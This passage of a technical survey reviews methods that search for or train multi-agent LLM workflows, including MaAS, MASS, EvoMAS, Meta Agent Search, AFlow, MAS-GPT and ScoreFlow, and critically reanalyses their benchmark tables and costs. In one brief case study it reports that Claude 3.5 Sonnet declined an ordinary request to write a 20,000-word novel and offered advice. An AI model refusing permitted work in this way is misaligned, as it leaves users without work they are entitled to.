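When Zhang and colleagues removed the cost term from MaAS, the cost per question rose by 37% on HumanEval and 49% on MATH, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Removing the early-exit operator raised the cost by 65% on HumanEval and 21% on MATH.

All the methods below ran on GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024. The first column gives average accuracy on five maths and programming benchmarks, and both cost columns are for MATH.

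| Method | Average accuracy (%) | GAIA (%) | Cost of the search | Cost of answering the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 77.5 | 4.7 | none | not given |
| GPTSwarm | 80.1 | 16.3 | $7.02 | $0.93 |
| AFlow | 82.3 | 8.0 | $22.50 | $1.66 |
| MaAS | 83.6 | 20.7 | $3.38 | $0.42 |

MaAS's cost saving over AFlow is a stronger result than its gain in accuracy. Answering the MATH questions with MaAS cost a quarter as much as with AFlow's workflow, and AFlow's search cost nearly seven times as much as MaAS's. MaAS was more accurate on MATH by half a point, or about three problems. The accuracy gap was larger on GAIA, as one would expect if tasks as different as reading a file and searching the web need different workflows.

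MaAS's accuracy also depends on a language model that rewrites the operators from feedback during training, changing their prompts and temperature and sometimes merging or splitting their parts. Without this rewriting, accuracy fell to 48.2% on MATH and 90.2% on HumanEval, below AFlow's 51.3% and 90.9%, while the cost per question on MATH hardly changed. So the probabilities used to choose operators seem to explain why MaAS is cheap, but it needed the rewritten operators to match or beat AFlow's accuracy.

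### MASS: tuning the prompts before choosing the structure

A search that compares structures while the prompts stay fixed can reject a good structure because of a bad prompt. In *Multi-Agent Design*, the standard debate prompts, written for Gemini, scored 0% on the programming benchmark MBPP when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a single Claude agent scored 67.5%. A search that relied on this score would reject debate for programming, though the more likely fault is in the prompts' instructions for giving the answer.

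MASS uses a short list of building blocks and tunes each block's prompts before it selects a way to combine them. "Aggregate" runs several agents in parallel and picks the most consistent answer. "Reflect" adds rounds of criticism and revision, and "debate" adds rounds in which agents read each other's answers and update their own. For some tasks, the list also includes a summarizer or a tool that runs code.

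The search has three stages:

1. **Prompts of each block.** MASS tunes a single agent with MIPRO. It then tunes the smallest version of each block, such as two solvers and one debater, and records how well it does on the validation set.
2. **Topology.** The block's score divided by the single agent's score is its influence. A softmax, a formula that turns numbers into probabilities, converts the influences into a chance of inclusion for each block. MASS samples ten workflows of limited size from the blocks that survive this draw, scores each workflow three times and keeps the best.
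3. **Prompts of the whole.** MIPRO tunes all the prompts in the winning workflow together, since a solver that feeds a vote may need different instructions from one that works alone.

Unlike GPTSwarm, MASS computes its probabilities once and doesn't update them. The softmax magnifies small differences, so three blocks with influences of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 get probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The validation sets held only 50 to 100 questions, so part of any small difference in influence is luck. If a single agent gets 30 of 50 questions right, one more correct answer for a block nearly doubles that block's odds relative to the others.

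MASS also fixes the order of the blocks in advance (summarize, reflect, debate, aggregate), so it searches over which blocks to include and how many agents or rounds to give them, rather than over every possible link. On MATH, debate was the best block in the first stage, but the final design had nine parallel solvers and no debate.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the finished systems averaged 78.8% over eight tasks. A hand-designed debate averaged 70.3%, Meta Agent Search 69.7% and a single agent reasoning step by step 65.3%. The ablation in *Multi-Agent Design* follows the score from stage to stage. These are the test results for three of the tasks, together with the mean of all eight:

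| Point in the search | MATH | HotPotQA | MBPP | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untuned | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Single agent, tuned prompt | 79.3 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Best block, tuned prompts (stage 1) | 80.0 | 62.5 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Best topology (stage 2) | 83.0 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| All prompts tuned together (stage 3) | 84.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 | 78.8 |

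*Multi-Agent Design* argues from these results that prompts matter most and that other searches have neglected them. The table supports the second claim better than the first. Of the total gain of about 15 points, about 6 come from prompts alone, with 4.5 from tuning the single agent and 1.5 from the final tuning. Choosing the topology adds 3.2. The largest step, 6.2 points, is from the tuned single agent to the best tuned block, which already has several agents. This step combines the effects of prompts and structure, since choosing debate over a single agent is a structural decision even though it happens in a stage named after prompts.

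The balance also differs between tasks. On MATH, tuning the prompt of one agent produced 17 of the 22 points gained. On MBPP, the same tuning lowered the score slightly, and switching to the best block then added 13 points. One of the blocks available for MBPP runs the code against test cases and returns the errors, which a single agent does not receive.

Another comparison, with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, changes only the prompt optimizer inside MASS. MASS scored 73.3% with the older method APE, 78.2% with DSPy's bootstrapped examples, and 81.0% with MIPRO. Changing the optimizer shifted the score by almost eight points, though the chosen topology may also have differed between runs.

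### EvoMAS: choosing again during the task

MaAS picks a workflow for each question before the first call runs. On a long task, though, the next step often depends on the results of earlier ones. In *EvoMAS*, Xu, Ke and colleagues (2026) train a system that builds a new workflow at every stage of a task.

One example, a question from GAIA, is how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the shortest distance from the Earth to the Moon at his marathon pace. A planner splits this into finding his pace, finding the distance and calculating the time. For each subtask, a small trained network called the workflow adapter assembles a workflow of up to three layers from a fixed pool of agents, and each agent receives the outputs of every agent in the previous layer. An evaluator, a language model with search tools, then judges whether the subtask succeeded. Its verdict goes into a written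 record of the task so far, and the adapter receives a short version of that record before it builds the next workflow.

Training uses REINFORCE, as in GPTSwarm, and in the main experiments only the final answer earns a reward. Every workflow chosen along the way shares that reward equally, including any that contributed nothing. Xu and colleagues tested pools of four and seven agents on GAIA, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert-written questions, and on DeepResearcher, a set of research-style questions. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

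| System | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | HLE | DeepResearcher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 22.2 | 7.1 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 29.8 |
| GPTSwarm | 33.3 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| MaAS | 22.2 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 34.8 |
| EvoMAS, 4 agents | 55.6 | 14.2 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| EvoMAS, 7 agents | 66.7 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 65.0 |

The test sets were probably tiny, since all the scores fit sets of 9, 14, 10 and 10 questions, in column order. If so, the larger EvoMAS solved 27 of 43 tasks, MaAS 14 and GPT-4o 12. A 13-task lead over MaAS is unlikely to be luck, but the scores on individual benchmarks are not very informative, and the result doesn't show how models released after 2024 would perform.

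It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from changing the workflow during the task. By the same count, the smaller pool solved 18 tasks, so nine of the 13 extra tasks came with the three added agents. One of these browses the web, one writes several answers and one refines its own work. Xu and colleagues also added the planner, the evaluator and the written record to a fixed workflow, and its results improved too, even though its topology stayed the same.

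On the hardest tasks, training on final answers alone had the same problem as in the two-edge example, because when every sampled run fails, there is no successful run to reinforce. On GAIA level 3, which had only four validation tasks, the adapter did not solve any until Xu and colleagues also rewarded it based on the evaluator's verdict on each stage. They left this reward out of their main experiments because it trains the adapter to satisfy another model's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas the benchmark can check a final answer.

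## Searching over workflow code: Meta Agent Search and AFlow

GPTSwarm, MaAS and MASS choose among agents, links and blocks that people supplied. Meta Agent Search and AFlow, both from 2024, have a language model write the workflow as a program, so a search can also produce loops, conditions or kinds of calls that nobody specified in advance. Neither method trains any weights or probabilities. In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent reads earlier designs and their scores, then writes the next design. The influence of the scores is therefore harder to trace than in GPTSwarm, where each score changes the edge probabilities by a known amount.

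### One round of Meta Agent Search

For ARC, Hu and colleagues seeded the archive with five hand-designed agents: chain of thought; a vote over five chains of thought; Self-Refine, in which a critic comments on an answer and a solver revises it, up to five times; a two-round debate among agents with different roles; and Quality-Diversity, which collects several deliberately different answers and combines them. Each round then has five steps:

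1. The meta agent receives the whole archive, the framework's code, a description of the benchmark and examples of common coding mistakes. It returns its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code.
2. It compares its proposal with the archive and decides whether the design is interesting enough. If not, it proposes another. It also looks for mistakes and possible improvements.
3. It checks the proposal once more. The paper's main text describes both reviews as a way to ensure novelty, but the second prompt asks only for corrections to the code.
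4. The program runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
5. The agent and its score go into the archive, however low the score is.

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent receives every earlier design and chooses what to build on, with no separate step for selecting a parent design. A score therefore affects the next design only if the meta agent takes it into account. Designs are selected strictly by score only at the end, when the researchers take the best agents from the archive.

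### The ARC search

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only easy puzzles with grids of at most 5×5 cells. Their agents had to write the rule as code, and the framework provided one tool to test the code on the example grids and another to apply it to the new grid. GPT-4o designed the agents over 25 rounds, and GPT-3.5 ran them. Each agent attempted the 20 validation puzzles and the 60 test puzzles five times.

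In round 3 the meta agent wrote a design that produces several solutions, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs reused it. The winner's feedback mechanism took longer to develop. Feedback from several sources first appeared in round 5, experts who each judge one quality of the code, such as efficiency or simplicity, in round 11, and simulated human feedback in round 12. These ideas did not score well at first, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that low-scoring designs can be useful stepping stones. However, they base this interpretation on a single run, and they did not rerun the search without those designs to see whether it would still have found something as good.

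The winner, which the meta agent named the Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, works like this:

1. Five calls each write a program. The agent keeps only the programs that solve at least one of the example grids.
2. For each remaining program, one call writes "human-like" feedback, and three more write feedback as experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity.
3. Another call rewrites each program three times, using the feedback.
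4. The agent ranks the programs by how many examples they solve. A last call reads the top three and writes the final program.

This can take up to 41 model calls, compared with five or six for the vote over chains of thought.

The feedback also doesn't reach the rewriting call in readable form. To avoid repetition, the published code splits all the feedback into words, puts them in a Python set and joins them up again, which removes duplicates but also loses the word order. The agent still had the best test score of the run. Its success probably owes more to the repeated attempts and the tests on the example grids than to the experts' advice, and any advice on readability has no bearing on whether a grid is correct. This is another example of the credit-assignment problem, in which a part that contributes little can survive and even look like the key invention.

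The winning agent succeeded in 41 of 300 attempts at the test puzzles (13.7% ± 3.9 points), and the best hand-designed agent, the vote, succeeded in 24 (8.0% ± 3.2 points). The real uncertainty is larger, because these margins match what 300 separate puzzles would give, and the test used 60 puzzles with five attempts each. The winner's score probably also includes some luck, because it is the highest of all the test scores in the run.

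### Reading, maths, general knowledge and science

Hu and colleagues ran separate 30-round searches on four other benchmarks, again with GPT-4o designing agents for GPT-3.5. They added two more hand-designed agents to the comparison, one that first asks for the principles behind a question and one that first picks a role such as an expert. They also ran OPRO, a method that optimizes only the prompt. DROP tests reading comprehension, and its F1 score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. The other scores are percentages of correct answers:

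| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 (role assignment) | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 (debate) | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 (vote) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 (Self-Refine) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on reading and maths are far too large to be noise from the choice of test questions. The gain on GPQA is three points, with a margin of about 3.2 points on each score, so it could be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the science and general-knowledge questions, whereas checking and repetition could catch its mistakes in reading and arithmetic. This explanation is consistent with the limits of a frozen model, though they did not test it directly.

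The last column comes from searches that started without any hand-designed agents. On maths, this scored 14 points higher than starting with them. Hu and colleagues say the lack of examples may have encouraged the meta agent to explore more widely. But they report only one result for each kind of start, so the gap may also come from variation between runs of the same search. The margins they give don't cover this variation, because they measure only how the final agent's score varies with the test questions.

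Some of the agents these runs produced are large. In the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, four experts answer the question, three critics review each answer, the experts revise their answers and a final call makes the decision, for a total of 21 calls. The Divide and Conquer Agent splits a question into sub-problems and passes them to experts in turn. Each expert receives only its own sub-problem, even if solving it requires the result of an earlier one. Both designs resemble a human organisation, and nothing in the search favoured smaller agents because cost did not count.

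### Moving the agents to other tasks and models

An agent that works only on the benchmark used to select it may be exploiting quirks of that benchmark. Hu and colleagues therefore ran three of the best MGSM agents unchanged on other tasks. The top one, the Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On GSM-Hard, a version with more awkward numbers, it scored 31.2% against 18.0%. On two easier maths sets, where chain of thought already scored 78% and 89%, the best transferred agents scored three or four points higher than the best hand-designed ones.

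Outside maths, the results were mixed. All three agents beat the hand-designed ones on DROP by at least 4.6 points, but only one beat them on MMLU, and none matched Self-Refine's 31.6% on GPQA. The agents seem to have carried over something useful for calculation and careful reading, but the claim that they consistently outperform the baselines is too strong.

The GSM8K baselines also look weak. GPT-3.5 with chain of thought scored only 34.9% in this framework. In the DSPy experiments, a version of the same model scored about 72% with chain of thought and some worked examples, higher than the best transferred agent. Hu and colleagues gave no worked examples on maths, and their framework requires every answer in a strict JSON format, which may have lowered the scores of a model of that generation. Some of the search's gain could therefore come from compensating for a poor setup.

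For the test on other models, Hu and colleagues took the three ARC agents with the highest test accuracy on GPT-3.5 and ran them with newer models on ARC. These are percentages of puzzles solved:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 6.0 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 25.3 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
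| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The order of the three agents reverses on the newer models. The third-placed agent becomes the best on all three, and the winner on GPT-3.5 falls slightly behind plain Self-Refine on both Claude models. Hu and colleagues note that the new best agent has simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, and conclude that GPT-3.5 needed the complex feedback because it was poor at judging answers. But the winner's feedback arrived as scrambled words, and the three agents scored within a point of each other on GPT-3.5, so its first place may also have been due to chance. Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with plain chain of thought solved 25.3% of the puzzles, nearly twice as many as the best agent the search found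 for GPT-3.5.

### AFlow: one edit at a time

Zhang and colleagues see the archive as the main weakness of Meta Agent Search. They argue that it fills the prompt with complete workflows, most of them irrelevant to the next step, and that the meta agent keeps exploring without improving anything. AFlow, which they presented as a talk at ICLR 2025, makes one change to one workflow at each step and records which changes helped.

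AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs, where each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. In AFlow, each node is a whole workflow, and each branch is an edit that turns one workflow into another. The root is a blank template containing a single model call with no special prompt.

Before the search starts, AFlow runs the template five times on the validation questions and keeps those whose scores vary most. This saves money on questions that every workflow gets right, but it could also remove questions that the template always fails and a better workflow might solve. The filter may have had little effect in practice. GPT-4o mini ran at temperature 0, where repeated runs rarely differ, and the scores in a published log for MATH are consistent with a validation set of 119 problems, nearly the full 20% of the 617 available.

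Each round then has four steps:

1. **Selection.** AFlow draws a parent at random from the three best workflows and the template, with higher chances for higher scores.
2. **Expansion.** The meta agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the parent, all earlier edits to it with their results, and logs of wrong answers next to the expected ones. It makes one modification, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.
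3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
4. **Backpropagation.** The edit and its result go into the parent's record, and the score goes into a list of all workflows.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

The last step is simpler in AFlow than in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, where a result changes the value of every node above it and the program uses those values to walk down from the root. AFlow records the result only at the immediate parent and picks the next parent from a ranked list. It therefore drops a workflow whose own score is low, even if one edit would have fixed it. Meta Agent Search, by contrast, keeps showing such designs to its meta agent.

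### How strongly AFlow favours its best workflow

The chance that workflow `i` becomes the next parent is:

`P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))`

Here `n` is the number of candidates, `sᵢ` is the score of workflow `i` and `s_max` is the best score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal share, and the second is a softmax that favours high scores. λ sets the balance between the two, and α sets how strongly the softmax responds to differences in score. Zhang and colleagues give λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

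The effect of α depends on whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Suppose one workflow solves 55% of the questions and another solves 50%. With scores as fractions, the gap is 0.05 and exp(−0.4 × 0.05) is 0.98. The softmax gives the better workflow a probability of 0.505, so its total chance of being selected is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.505, or 50.4%, which is almost even. With scores as percentages, the gap is 5, exp(−0.4 × 5) is 0.135, the softmax probability is 0.881 and the total chance is 80.5%.

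The paper leaves the choice open. Its search log records scores as fractions, while its results tables use percentages. The pseudocode in the appendix also has the two constants the other way round, with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2:

| Constants | Scale of the scores | Chance of the better workflow | Chance of the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 | 0 to 100 | 80.5% | 19.5% |
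| λ = 0.4, α = 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| λ = 0.4, α = 0.2 | 0 to 100 | 63.9% | 36.1% |

The MATH log helps to narrow this down because it records the parent of every workflow. The best workflow appeared in round 5, so it could be chosen as a parent in the 14 rounds from 6 to 19. AFlow chose it twice. With the main text's constants and percentages, AFlow would choose it about six times on average, and two or fewer times in only about 2% of searches. The average would be 3.5 times with fractions, and 4.6 with the appendix's constants and percentages. AFlow is therefore unlikely to have used the first setting, which favors the best workflow most strongly of the four, but one search isn't enough to distinguish among the other three.

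In each of the remaining settings, the best workflow in this log has at most about a one-in-three chance of becoming the next parent, compared with one in four under an equal draw among four candidates. The scores determine which workflows make the shortlist but then only mildly affect the draw. As in Meta Agent Search, the score matters most at the end, when the search returns the workflow with the highest validation score.

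### A search on MATH, edit by edit

The blank template solved 48.7% of the validation problems. The path to the best workflow took three edits:

- In round 2, the meta agent added the Programmer operator, which writes Python code, runs it and tries again if it fails. A further call turned the output into a formatted solution. The score rose to 52.4%.
- In round 3, it added an operator that generates several solutions and picks the most consistent one. The score rose to 52.8%.
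- In round 5, it added a call that writes a detailed step-by-step solution and had the selection step compare the different approaches. The score rose to 55.1%.

More than half of the gain came from the first edit, which let the workflow run code. The new prompt in that round also asked for the final answer inside a LaTeX box, the notation that MATH uses, so some of the improvement may come from formatting rather than better mathematics. Nobody had told the meta agent how the scoring worked, but Zhang and colleagues say it picked up the format from the logs of wrong answers.

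Of the 18 edits in the log, five scored higher than their parent. Three scored exactly zero, presumably because the code didn't run.

The meta agent also repeated itself, although the record of earlier edits is meant to prevent this. Three of its edits to the round 2 workflow had almost the same stated aim, adding a choice among several solutions, and they scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Three similar edits to the round 3 workflow, adding a step-by-step solution and a comparison, scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 50.4%. The code and prompts presumably differed in detail, but scores for the same structural idea varied by about five points, more than any single edit on the winning path gained. Both the ideas and the selection of the best of several attempts therefore contributed to the final score.

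Explanations of single edits need caution for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues say that performance fell to 43.4% in round 8 because the Programmer operator was removed. But that workflow's parent was the blank template, which had no Programmer operator.

### Results on six benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow with six hand-designed methods, counting a plain call to the model, and with their own run of Meta Agent Search. GPT-4o mini ran all the workflows. For MATH they used only problems of the highest difficulty level. HotPotQA and DROP scores are F1, and the others are percentages of tasks solved:

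| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini alone | Best hand-designed method | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

The best hand-designed method on average was the vote over five chains of thought. AFlow's headline improvements of 5.7% over manual methods and 19.5% over automated ones are relative, and correspond to 4.3 and 13.1 percentage points.

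The two largest gains over the hand-designed methods, on MBPP and MATH, come from workflows that run code. The best MBPP workflow, found in round 14, writes three programs, picks one, tests it on the first test case supplied with the problem, and repairs it if it fails. Voting and debate, as the paper describes them, never run a program, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a better arrangement of calls from the benefit of running code. On HotPotQA, the best workflow takes three answers, selects one and shortens it to just the name or phrase. Extra words lower an F1 score, and Zhang and colleagues count correct formatting as one source of the improvement there. On GSM8K, the model alone already solved 92.7% of problems, which left little room for improvement.

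Meta Agent Search did strangely badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet designed agents for 30 rounds, and the result scored lower than a plain call to GPT-4o mini on five of the six benchmarks. The archive normally starts with simple agents such as chain of thought, which averaged 74.7% in the same comparison, so a search that could fall back on them shouldn't end up at 67.2%. Perhaps the final choice excluded these starting agents, or the framework's output format reduced accuracy with this model. Either way, the 13-point lead reflects the conditions of this rerun more than the value of tree search.

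Zhang and colleagues show one of the poor designs, a 14-call workflow that Meta Agent Search produced for HotPotQA. Three experts answer, then there are two rounds of "knowledge retrieval", verification and refinement, and a last call summarizes everything. The retrieval call is supposed to fetch information from a knowledge base, but the workflow isn't connected to one, so the model can only write down what it already knows or invent something. AFlow's workflow for the same benchmark needs five calls.

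### How much people had already designed

AFlow's operators include reviewing, voting, testing code and writing programs. To test how much they matter, Zhang and colleagues ran the search on GSM8K without them. The resulting workflow still scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with operators and 92.8% for the best hand-designed method. GSM8K scores are already so high that we can infer almost nothing from this result about harder tasks, where lacking a code tool would probably hurt more.

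The search without operators produced a workflow that solves each problem in three ways (by algebra, with a diagram and by estimation) and then compares the answers. Zhang and colleagues call this an independent discovery of the ensemble. But AFlow's standard prompt contains an instruction to consider reviewing, revising and ensembles, along with an explanation that an ensemble generates several answers and then votes on or combines them. Unless Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for this experiment, the idea came from the people who wrote it. The prompt also contains the statement that "complex graphs may yield better results", though it limits the complexity to 10. When a search like this favours votes and reviews, the prompt is part of the reason, along with the scores.

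### Other models, costs and tasks without an answer key

On HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues ran one search with GPT-4o mini inside the workflows and another with DeepSeek-V2.5, and then tried both winners on four models:

| Model running the workflow | Best hand-designed method | Workflow found with GPT-4o mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
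| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Both workflows transferred well to other models, except for the DeepSeek workflow on GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows. But the test set had only about 131 problems, so the 3.9-point gap between the two workflows on GPT-4o mini amounts to five problems.

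The paper's abstract also claims that smaller models can outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of its cost. In the detailed figures, that is the cost of using DeepSeek-V2.5 to run the workflow found with GPT-4o mini, which only tied with a plain call to GPT-4o at 93.9%. The workflows that beat GPT-4o cost 5.9% and 8.1% as much and solved about one more problem. The evidence for savings is stronger when the methods use the same model. On GPT-4o mini, AFlow's workflow solved about four more problems than the vote over five answers, for less than a third of the cost.

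Two small case studies tested AFlow on tasks without reference answers, using GPT-4o as the judge. The first task was to write a 20,000-word novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own declined and offered advice on how to start. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that writes an outline, then character profiles, then one chapter at a time. Its novel was 27,000 words long. GPT-4o gave it 20 points out of 20, and three paid human raters gave it 19.3 on average. The second task was to propose research ideas. GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on which workflows were best and worst, but GPT-4o gave the worst one, from round 4, 17.6 points, while the humans gave it 9.7.

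## Training the model that designs the workflow

Meta Agent Search and AFlow leave the meta agent's weights unchanged, so a search on another benchmark starts with the same model as before. In 2025, researchers began using benchmark scores to train the designer, the language model that writes the workflows. (GPTSwarm, MaAS and the EvoMAS system of Xu and colleagues also keep what they learn, but as link probabilities or in a small network that picks from a fixed list.)

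### Choosing among proposals and changing the proposer

Suppose a designer writes a good workflow for some kind of task 5% of the time. If the scores are reliable, drawing 20 workflows and keeping the best finds a good one in 64% of searches (1 − 0.95^20). But the search doesn't change the designer, so each new workflow still has a 5% chance of being good. Training the designer changes that chance. If it rises to 50%, two draws find a good workflow 75% of the time.

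*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off. Updating a model's weights is slower and harder to reverse than changing the prompts, tools and code around it, but the gains last and can apply to many tasks.

Meta Agent Search falls somewhere in between, since the archive in the prompt also affects what the model is likely to write. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested how the archive affects results on reading, maths, general knowledge and science questions. The selected agents averaged 52.2% on the test sets when the meta agent received all earlier designs, 55.9% when it received only the seven starting agents, and 55.2% when it received the seven best designs so far. These gaps are uncertain because each setting had three runs and results differed widely between runs, but there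 is no sign that the growing archive helped the meta agent design better agents.

### MAS-GPT: imitating workflows that scored well

*MAS-GPT* (Ye, Tang et al., 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions paired with workflows. In a single call, the trained model takes one question and writes a short explanation and a Python function containing the agents' prompts and the order of the calls.

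Ye and colleagues had to create the training pairs themselves:

1. They collected questions with checkable answers from five benchmarks, including MATH, GSM8K and MBPP, and more than 40 workflows, some from earlier papers and some of their own.
2. They ran every workflow on every question, with Llama-3-70B making the calls, and scored each answer 1 or 0.
3. They grouped similar questions, added up each workflow's scores within the group and assigned the top workflow to the whole group.
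4. Another language model adapted that workflow to each question and wrote the explanation. They kept the adapted version only if it scored at least as well as the original.

This produced 11,442 pairs containing 7,580 different workflows. The training loss for each pair is `−log π(w | q)`, where `π(w | q)` is the designer's probability of writing the explanation and workflow `w` for question `q`. Lowering the loss makes the stored workflow more likely. The scores affect only the choice of examples, so the designer doesn't learn which workflows failed or how much better one scored than another.

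Ye and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH fell from 68.7% to 60.3% when they did not group the questions and instead gave each one a random workflow from those that had answered it correctly. They explain that a model struggles to learn when similar questions are paired with different workflows. One correct answer is also weak evidence that a workflow is good, since almost any workflow can answer an easy question.

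With Llama-3-70B running the workflows, MAS-GPT averaged 65.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the best baseline, a vote over several answers. About half of that lead comes from GSM-Hard, where MAS-GPT scored 62.4% and the vote scored 47.2%. MAS-GPT also scored 3.5 points higher on MATH than a workflow that AFlow had optimized for that benchmark.

### ScoreFlow: using the size of the difference

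In *ScoreFlow*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also trained the designer on workflows that did badly. Their designer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, receives a question, formatting rules and a list of operators like AFlow's, and writes a Python workflow, including the prompts for the operators. In each of three rounds, it writes eight workflows per training question and GPT-4o mini runs them. Any two workflows for the same question with different scores form a training pair.

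On MATH, ScoreFlow would generate roughly 2,900 workflows from about 120 training questions and run each workflow three times on a single question, for a total of about 8,700 rollouts. AFlow's search on MATH used up to 12,000 rollouts to test about 20 workflows.

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more likely relative to the worse one. For each workflow, DPO measures how much its probability has changed:

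`r = β · log( π(workflow | question) / π_ref(workflow | question) )`

Here `π` is the designer in training, `π_ref` is a fixed copy of it and `β` is a constant. A positive `r` means the workflow has become more likely. Ordinary DPO minimizes `−log σ(r_w − r_l)`, where `w` is the winner, `l` is the loser and `σ` is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues add the scores `s_w` and `s_l`:

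`L = −log σ( s_w · r_w − (1 − s_l) · r_l )`

They also sample training pairs with probability proportional to `(s_w − s_l)³`, because a small score difference is more likely to be noise.

Take two workflows for the same question that score 0.9 and 0.4:

- The difference is 0.5, so the pair has a sampling weight of 0.5³ = 0.125. A pair scoring 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 0.001, so training uses it 125 times less often.
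- The winner's `r` is multiplied by 0.9 and the loser's by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Before the first update both values of `r` are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.
- The first update pushes the winner's `r` up with a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the loser's down with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. In ordinary DPO both strengths would be 0.5.
- Suppose training moves the winner's `r` to 0.2 and the loser's to −0.1. The loss falls to −log σ(0.18 + 0.06) = 0.580. If `β` were 0.1, the designer would now be 7.4 times as likely to write the first workflow for this question, and about a third as likely to write the second.

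ScoreFlow uses the comparison between two workflows to train the model that designs them, and can then discard both. AFlow would store both workflows with their scores and keep using the same meta agent.

For a pair scoring 1 and 0, the new loss equals the ordinary DPO loss. On tasks with right or wrong answers, any advantage must therefore come from how the method handles pairs with intermediate scores, which occur when repeated runs give different results.

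Wang and colleagues compared several ways of training the same designer. These are test scores with GPT-4o mini running the workflows. The average covers six benchmarks:

| Method | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 51.7 | 76.6 |
| AFlow | 55.8 | 80.6 |
| ScoreFlow, imitating high-scoring workflows | 54.8 | 81.1 |
| ScoreFlow, reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | 55.2 | 81.3 |
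| ScoreFlow, ordinary DPO | 60.4 | 83.2 |
| ScoreFlow, DPO with scores | 64.4 | 85.3 |

When trained by imitation alone, the designer did little better than AFlow. Most of its lead appeared when it also learned from the losing workflows. The claimed improvement of 8.2% matches its lead over the average of all eight baselines, while its lead over AFlow, the strongest baseline, is 4.7 points. AFlow and Meta Agent Search also used GPT-4o mini as their meta agent in this comparison, which is weaker than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Zhang and colleagues used.

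Like MAS-GPT, ScoreFlow writes a new workflow for every question, which adds a call to the designer model each time. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) argues that this may be unnecessary when the questions are simple or similar in structure.

### Weak-for-Strong: rewarding improvement over several rounds

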